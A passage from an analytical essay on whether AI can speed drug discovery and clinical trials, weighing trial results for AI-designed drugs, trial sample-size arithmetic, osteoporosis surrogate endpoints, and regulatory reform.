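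The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and the safety results were mixed. According to IntuitionLabs, seven patients stopped treatment because of liver problems, although four were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease. In the high-dose group, 67 percent finished the course, compared with 88 percent on placebo. The trial is still encouraging for a target that AI chose, but a 12-week trial with about 18 people in each group cannot establish that the drug slows the disease.

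Insilico has since begun a Phase III trial, planned to treat about 320 patients for 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose on 9 September 2026, according to a later survey by IntuitionLabs (2026). If the trial succeeds, it will be strong evidence that AI can find a new target that works in patients, which Lowe doubted.

Recursion used software to compare images of diseased and healthy cells, then developed the drug REC-994 for cerebral cavernous malformation, a condition in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. In a Phase II trial, the malformations shrank in 50 percent of patients on the high dose and 28 percent on placebo. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025, saying that longer follow-up had not confirmed the early trend.

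Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has come closest to approval. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that helps drive inflammation in the skin. A Phase III trial compared it with Sotyktu, an approved pill with the same target. After 16 weeks, 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14 percent on Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The US regulator is expected to decide in mid-March 2027 whether Takeda may sell it.

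Whether zasocitinib would be the first approved AI-discovered drug depends on what counts as AI discovery. In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, Graham Heap of Takeda said that chemists at Nimbus Therapeutics designed the drug with help from Schrödinger, a company that uses "AI assisted design" to check how well compounds fit the enzyme it targets. But Schrödinger is best known for software that uses the laws of physics to calculate how molecules bind, whereas machine learning finds patterns in data. According to LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), Nimbus started with computational chemistry and physics-based design and added machine learning later.

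Zasocitinib is a success for computer-aided chemistry under either label. It also complicates Lowe's ranking, because it cleared the skin of two and a half times as many patients as Sotyktu, an earlier drug for the same target. It does not answer his doubts about target choice, since Sotyktu had already shown that blocking TYK2 works. If AI belongs in the name at all, "AI-designed" would be fairer than "AI-discovered".

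A well-designed drug can still be toxic. Schrödinger stopped work on SGR-2921, a cancer drug of its own, in August 2025 after two patients in a Phase I trial died from causes related to the treatment.

### Newer AI and models of whole cells

Optimists can reply that this record reflects old technology. A drug now in Phase III has usually spent three or four years in earlier human trials, so its designers worked without today's models. The mediocre Phase II results so far therefore do not show what AI can do in 2026, or whether newer AI is better at choosing targets.

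The optimists' larger hope is that AI will learn the missing biology. Hassabis has long wanted to build a virtual cell, a computer model of a complete cell on which researchers could try out drugs, and has suggested starting with yeast. The Virtual Biology Initiative aims to produce new cell data for training such models. If these models worked, a company could use them to test the effect of blocking a target and drop bad ideas before making any compounds.

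The amount of data needed is daunting. Researchers have measured hundreds of millions of single cells, but Koller points out that these cover relatively few interventions in few kinds of cell. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so testing every pair of genes in just one type of cell would take about 200 million experiments. Varying the dose or the stage of the disease would take even more.

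Koller thinks drug makers can do without all of that, and favours narrower models of particular diseases, built from measurements of human biology. Shaywitz adds that a prediction can be useful even when nobody understands the mechanism, as long as it reliably matches what later happens in people. Both arguments give AI a larger possible role than Lowe's does, because an AI that picked somewhat better targets for a few diseases would already save many trials.

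So far there is little evidence that models of cells can choose drugs that work in patients. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven deep-learning models on a much easier task, predicting how the activity of a cell's genes changes when researchers alter one or two of them. None did better than simple methods such as adding together the effects of altering each gene separately. Newer models may do better on that task, but nobody has yet shown that a virtual cell can predict which drugs will pass Phase II trials.

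Even an accurate model of a cell would leave out much of what happens in a patient. It might show that an osteoporosis pill stops bone-dissolving cells from working. But whether the pill keeps an 80-year-old woman from breaking a hip also depends on the quality of her remaining bone, how often she falls, and whether side effects make her stop taking it.

The first good test of the newest AI is years away. A drug designed in 2026 by a system such as Isomorphic's engine could enter human trials in 2027 at the earliest. At the usual pace, it would finish Phase II in 2030 or 2031.

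## Whether better drugs would make clinical trials shorter

Human trials and regulatory review take about 7.5 of the 12.5 years in the earlier calculation. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* gives a longer average for trials, 10.5 years, and notes that during that time developers can change only the dose, the choice of patients and the trial design, not the molecule. If AI is to shorten trials by making a better drug, it has to make that drug before Phase I.

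### Amodei's one-year estimate

Amodei agrees that bureaucracy slows trials, but he blames much of the delay on the drugs. Most of them help only a little, and a small benefit is hard to tell from chance, so companies have to run huge studies. Regulators also have to weigh a few extra months of life against serious side effects. He expects drugs that work very well to get through trials much faster.

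His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says took nine months to get approved and arguably should have taken about two. He concludes that a delay of about one year "end-to-end for a drug" is compatible with transforming medicine in 5 to 10 years, as long as companies test many drugs in parallel and need only a few tries.

Amodei was less specific in February 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials would go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". In the published transcript, Patel then supposes that they take a year. Ruxandra Teslo attributes that figure to Amodei in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, which is wrong about the interview but fair to his essay.

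The COVID vaccines are a mixed example. Pfizer's was about 95 percent effective, but the company still had to enroll some 43,000 people and wait for enough of them to catch the disease. By the final count, 170 had, 162 of them on placebo. The trial produced a result within months because the virus was spreading fast. The company also overlapped phases that usually follow one another, and regulators made the vaccine a priority. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still wanted at least half the participants followed for two months after their second dose before it would consider emergency use. The doses were three weeks apart, so that safety check alone would have taken longer than Amodei's two months.

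### Success rate, duration and strength of effect

Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, argues that Amodei confuses the chance that a drug proves safe and effective with the time it takes to find out. Recruiting 1,000 patients at 10 hospitals takes as long for a drug that will work as for one that won't.

Teslo doubts that AI can make a drug's success almost certain without many more trials, even if such certainty would, as an optimist could argue, make trials a formality. She distinguishes large trials that validate a drug, mostly in Phase III, from small early trials run mainly to learn how the drug and the disease behave in people. Today's models train mostly on data from cells and animals. To make near-certain predictions, they would need far more data from people, and those data come from the early trials, which also take time.

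Her distinction is sound, but Amodei's argument depends on a third quantity, the strength of the drug's effect. A drug can be almost certain to work and still help only slightly, and its trial will then be large. A strong effect reduces the number of patients a trial needs.

Statisticians have a rule of thumb for how many patients a trial needs. They first calculate the standardised effect, which is the difference between the two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit, the number of patients needed in each group is about 16 divided by the square of the standardised effect. Suppose that 20 patients join a month, doctors follow each one for 12 months, and start-up and analysis take another 12 months in total.

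| Standardised effect | Patients in both groups | Months of recruitment | Months for the whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 512 | 26 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 6 | 30 |
| 1.0 | 32 | 2 | 26 |

Doubling a drug's effect from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the number of patients needed by three quarters but shortens the trial by only two fifths. Doubling the effect again saves less than five months, because 24 months of the trial do not depend on the number of patients. The benefit of a strong drug may also appear sooner, which would allow shorter follow-up. Shorter follow-up works well for an infection that clears in days but poorly for a disease where doctors need to know whether the benefit lasts.

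Safety testing also requires a minimum number of patients, however well a drug works. By the rule of three, if none of the patients who take a drug suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about three divided by the number of patients. (If the risk per patient is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is roughly e<sup>−np</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3.) To rule out a side effect that occurs in 1 person in 1,000, a company therefore has to give the drug to about 3,000 people. Recruiting them at 20 a month would take more than 12 years, so large trials recruit at hundreds of hospitals.

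Regulators don't demand such certainty for every drug. A patient with a deadly cancer will accept a 1 in 1,000 risk in return for several more years of life. The same risk matters much more for a pill that millions of fairly healthy people would take for decades.

### Why osteoporosis trials are so large

Osteoporosis is Teslo's main example because researchers can already predict unusually well which drugs will work. When they remove a rat's ovaries, it loses bone much as women do after menopause, and drugs that help these rats usually help women too. By her figures, 83.7 percent of Phase III trials in osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8 percent across all diseases. Yet those trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and cost $500 million to $1 billion. She counts only two candidates left in late-stage development.

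The trials are so large because fractures are rare. If 2 percent of untreated patients break a hip within three years and a drug prevents 40 percent of those fractures, a trial needs about 7,700 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit. If the drug prevented 80 percent of the fractures, about 1,450 people would be enough, or the company could enrol about 2,900 and follow them for 18 months instead of three years. To that extent, Amodei is right that a much better drug would have a shorter trial, even in a slow disease.

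In practice the gain would be smaller, since bone takes time to respond to treatment and new drugs have to compete with old ones. According to *Proxy Praxis*, a case study from the US think tank IFP, Mary Bouxsein of Harvard Medical School warned in 2008 that because partly effective treatments already existed, proving a new one was better would take very large trials.

A large trial has also revealed a danger that a small one might have missed. Merck's odanacatib blocked an enzyme that bone-dissolving cells use, much like the pill in the earlier example. Merck spent 12 years on the programme and enrolled more than 16,000 women. It showed that the drug worked, but dropped it because a later analysis found a higher risk of stroke. IFP puts the cost at about $1.6 billion in today's money.

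Teslo concludes that the cost of proving benefit has driven investors away from osteoporosis. Poor sales of the drugs that do reach the market are probably another reason. According to IFP, fewer than 15 percent of patients who have had a fracture receive any treatment, and doctors often prescribe older, weaker drugs.

Her broader evidence comes from a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research money than solid tumours. About 92 percent of blood cancer approvals relied on early measurements instead of survival, compared with about half for solid tumours. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises research spending by 7 to 23 percent. The two groups of cancers differ in other ways too, so trial length may not explain the whole gap. But if she is even partly right, some good drugs designed by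 AI will never enter a long trial because nobody will fund it.

### Measuring bone density instead of fractures

The most direct way to shorten follow-up is to use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For osteoporosis, the obvious choice is bone density, which doctors have measured since the 1980s.

It took 12 years to get the FDA to formally accept hip bone density as a surrogate endpoint for fractures. Bouxsein and other academics began the effort in 2013. They pooled records of more than 150,000 people from 50 trials and found that the drugs that raised bone density most also tended to prevent the most fractures. They had this analysis by 2018, then spent seven years in the FDA's qualification process, which no surrogate endpoint had been through before. The FDA (2025) qualified hip bone density on 19 December 2025.

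This work required no new measurements or trials. IFP reports that the slowest part was obtaining old data. Companies had merged or sold their drugs, so the team had to trace each set of records and negotiate for it. The academics did this alongside their ordinary jobs, with about $2 million over the whole period, some of it from the National Dairy Council. AI could have helped clean and combine the files, but it could not have made companies hand them over. That would take a legal requirement or a condition attached to funding.

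IFP expects trials based on bone density to need 500 to 1,000 patients, less than 18 months and under $100 million. The time estimate looks too low, because the FDA accepted the change in density after 24 months as the measure, according to epocrates' *FDA qualifies hip bone density as surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis drug trials* (2026). With a year for start-up and analysis, such a trial would last at least three years, not counting recruitment. A shorter version may come later, since *Treatment-Related Changes in Total Hip Bone Mineral Density Are Applicable to Trials* (2025) also reports a strong link between density after 12 months and fractures. For now, the new endpoint reduces the number of patients and the cost far more than the length of a trial.

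Smaller trials also reveal less about safety. If 500 of 1,000 patients take the drug and none suffers a particular harm, the rule of three excludes only risks above about 1 in 170.

A surrogate can also mislead about benefit. Fluoride raised bone density but did not reduce fractures in a pivotal trial, because it made bone more brittle. IFP regards fluoride as an exception because it changes bone chemistry directly, while nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act through bone cells. IFP adds that animal tests would now stop such a drug before it reached patients.

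The same problem would be much harder in research on ageing, where the real outcome can take decades to appear. Amodei thinks researchers there may most need reliable biological markers that a treatment cannot improve without slowing ageing. AI could search for such markers, but nobody has a set of ageing trials comparable to the 50 finished trials in which the osteoporosis team could check bone density against fractures.

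### Recruitment, paperwork and permission

AI can already help run clinical trials. Teslo lists drafting submissions, choosing hospitals, matching patients to trials and handling data, though she expects only marginal gains without regulatory reform. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) describes Formation Bio, a start-up that uses AI to speed up trials. Amodei said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that Anthropic had worked with the drug company Novo Nordisk on clinical study reports, the long documents that set out a trial's results.

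In the calculation above, doubling recruitment to 40 patients a month would save 13 months for the weakest drug but only 3 for the drug with an effect of 0.5. Halving the year spent on start-up and analysis would save 6 months in either trial. With both improvements, the second drug's trial would take about 21 months instead of 30, including 12 months of follow-up.

AI might also make long trials cheaper without making them shorter. A reader of Teslo's essay at Asimov Press asked whether monitoring could become so cheap that investors would no longer mind the wait. Teslo's figures imply that an osteoporosis trial costs $50,000 to $60,000 per participant, which leaves a lot of room for savings, but we don't know how much of that cost AI could remove.

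Some delays can be shortened only by changing the rules. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. In the United States, a company must also submit an application to the FDA. Teslo says Australian sites can start dosing patients about twice as fast, though her evidence is informal interviews with people in the industry. Copying the Australian system would save months at the start of Phase I but no time in Phase III. She values it mainly because more early trials would produce more of the human data that AI lacks.

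The FDA has started to change some of its rules. In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase out animal tests for antibody drugs and replace them partly with computer models, so this change depends on AI. In June it announced vouchers that promise selected companies a review in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12, a change that required only an administrative decision. In July it let the company Entera Bio use bone density as the endpoint of its Phase III trial, five months before the agency finished qualifying the measure for everyone.

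Hassabis also wants to change the trial process, but only as the second step of his plan, after the design engine works and about a dozen AI drugs have won approval. Hvylya reports that he thinks "the real revolution will come" then, because regulators could check the models' past predictions against what happened in patients. Until then, he expects AI to help by simulating parts of human metabolism and matching patients to drugs based on their genes.

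At today's success rate, a dozen approvals would require about a hundred candidates. The shortcuts he then hopes for are also fairly modest. He suggests dropping some steps, such as animal testing, and speeding up the trials that set the dose. On the round figures given earlier, removing animal safety studies and Phase I would save at most two and a half years. He does not propose skipping the large trials that show whether a drug works.

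### More candidates for the same trials

Faster design could make trials slower if many more drugs compete for the same patients. Bruce Booth, a biotechnology investor who is optimistic about AI, made this argument in October 2026. According to Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Booth thinks AI models work best on targets that researchers already know well, so they will produce many similar drugs. He counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets. He expects shortages of capacity for safety testing and manufacturing, and competition for trial patients. He thinks this will make the industry less productive for three to five years before productivity improves, even if patients eventually get the best drug from each crowded field.

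a16z's *Uneven Frontiers*, a newsletter from a venture capital firm that invests in the field, notes that the number of candidates has roughly doubled while approvals have stayed at around 50 a year. That fits Booth's view but does not prove it. Many of the added candidates may be too recent to have finished trials, and others may simply have failed.

Amodei shares the worry. He told Patel that AI would find drugs so quickly that "the pipeline will get jammed up", and he wants the approval process rebuilt for drugs whose benefits are obvious. Stronger drugs would also relieve some of the crowding, since the 512 patients in one trial of a weak drug could fill four trials of a drug twice as strong. The flood of similar drugs that Booth describes would make the crowding worse, because the difference between two good drugs is usually small and takes a large trial to detect.

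He also argues that regulators in rich countries find it hard to hold back a product that is clearly the best available and worth a lot of money. Patients with a fatal disease would demand such a drug, and doctors would struggle to justify giving anyone a placebo. Teslo acknowledges that companies can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, and that the FDA has faster routes for such drugs, but she does not think this can work for most diseases.

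The history of the leukaemia drug imatinib supports both of them. In its first trial, which began in 1998, nearly every patient on an adequate dose responded. The FDA approved it in May 2001, before its Phase III trial had finished. Approval took less than half the usual time, but almost three times Amodei's one year. Doctors could see within weeks that the drug was working, because patients' blood counts returned to normal. A pill that prevented Alzheimer's in healthy people of 60 would give no such sign, and without a trusted surrogate its makers would have to wait years for the people on placebo to fall ill.
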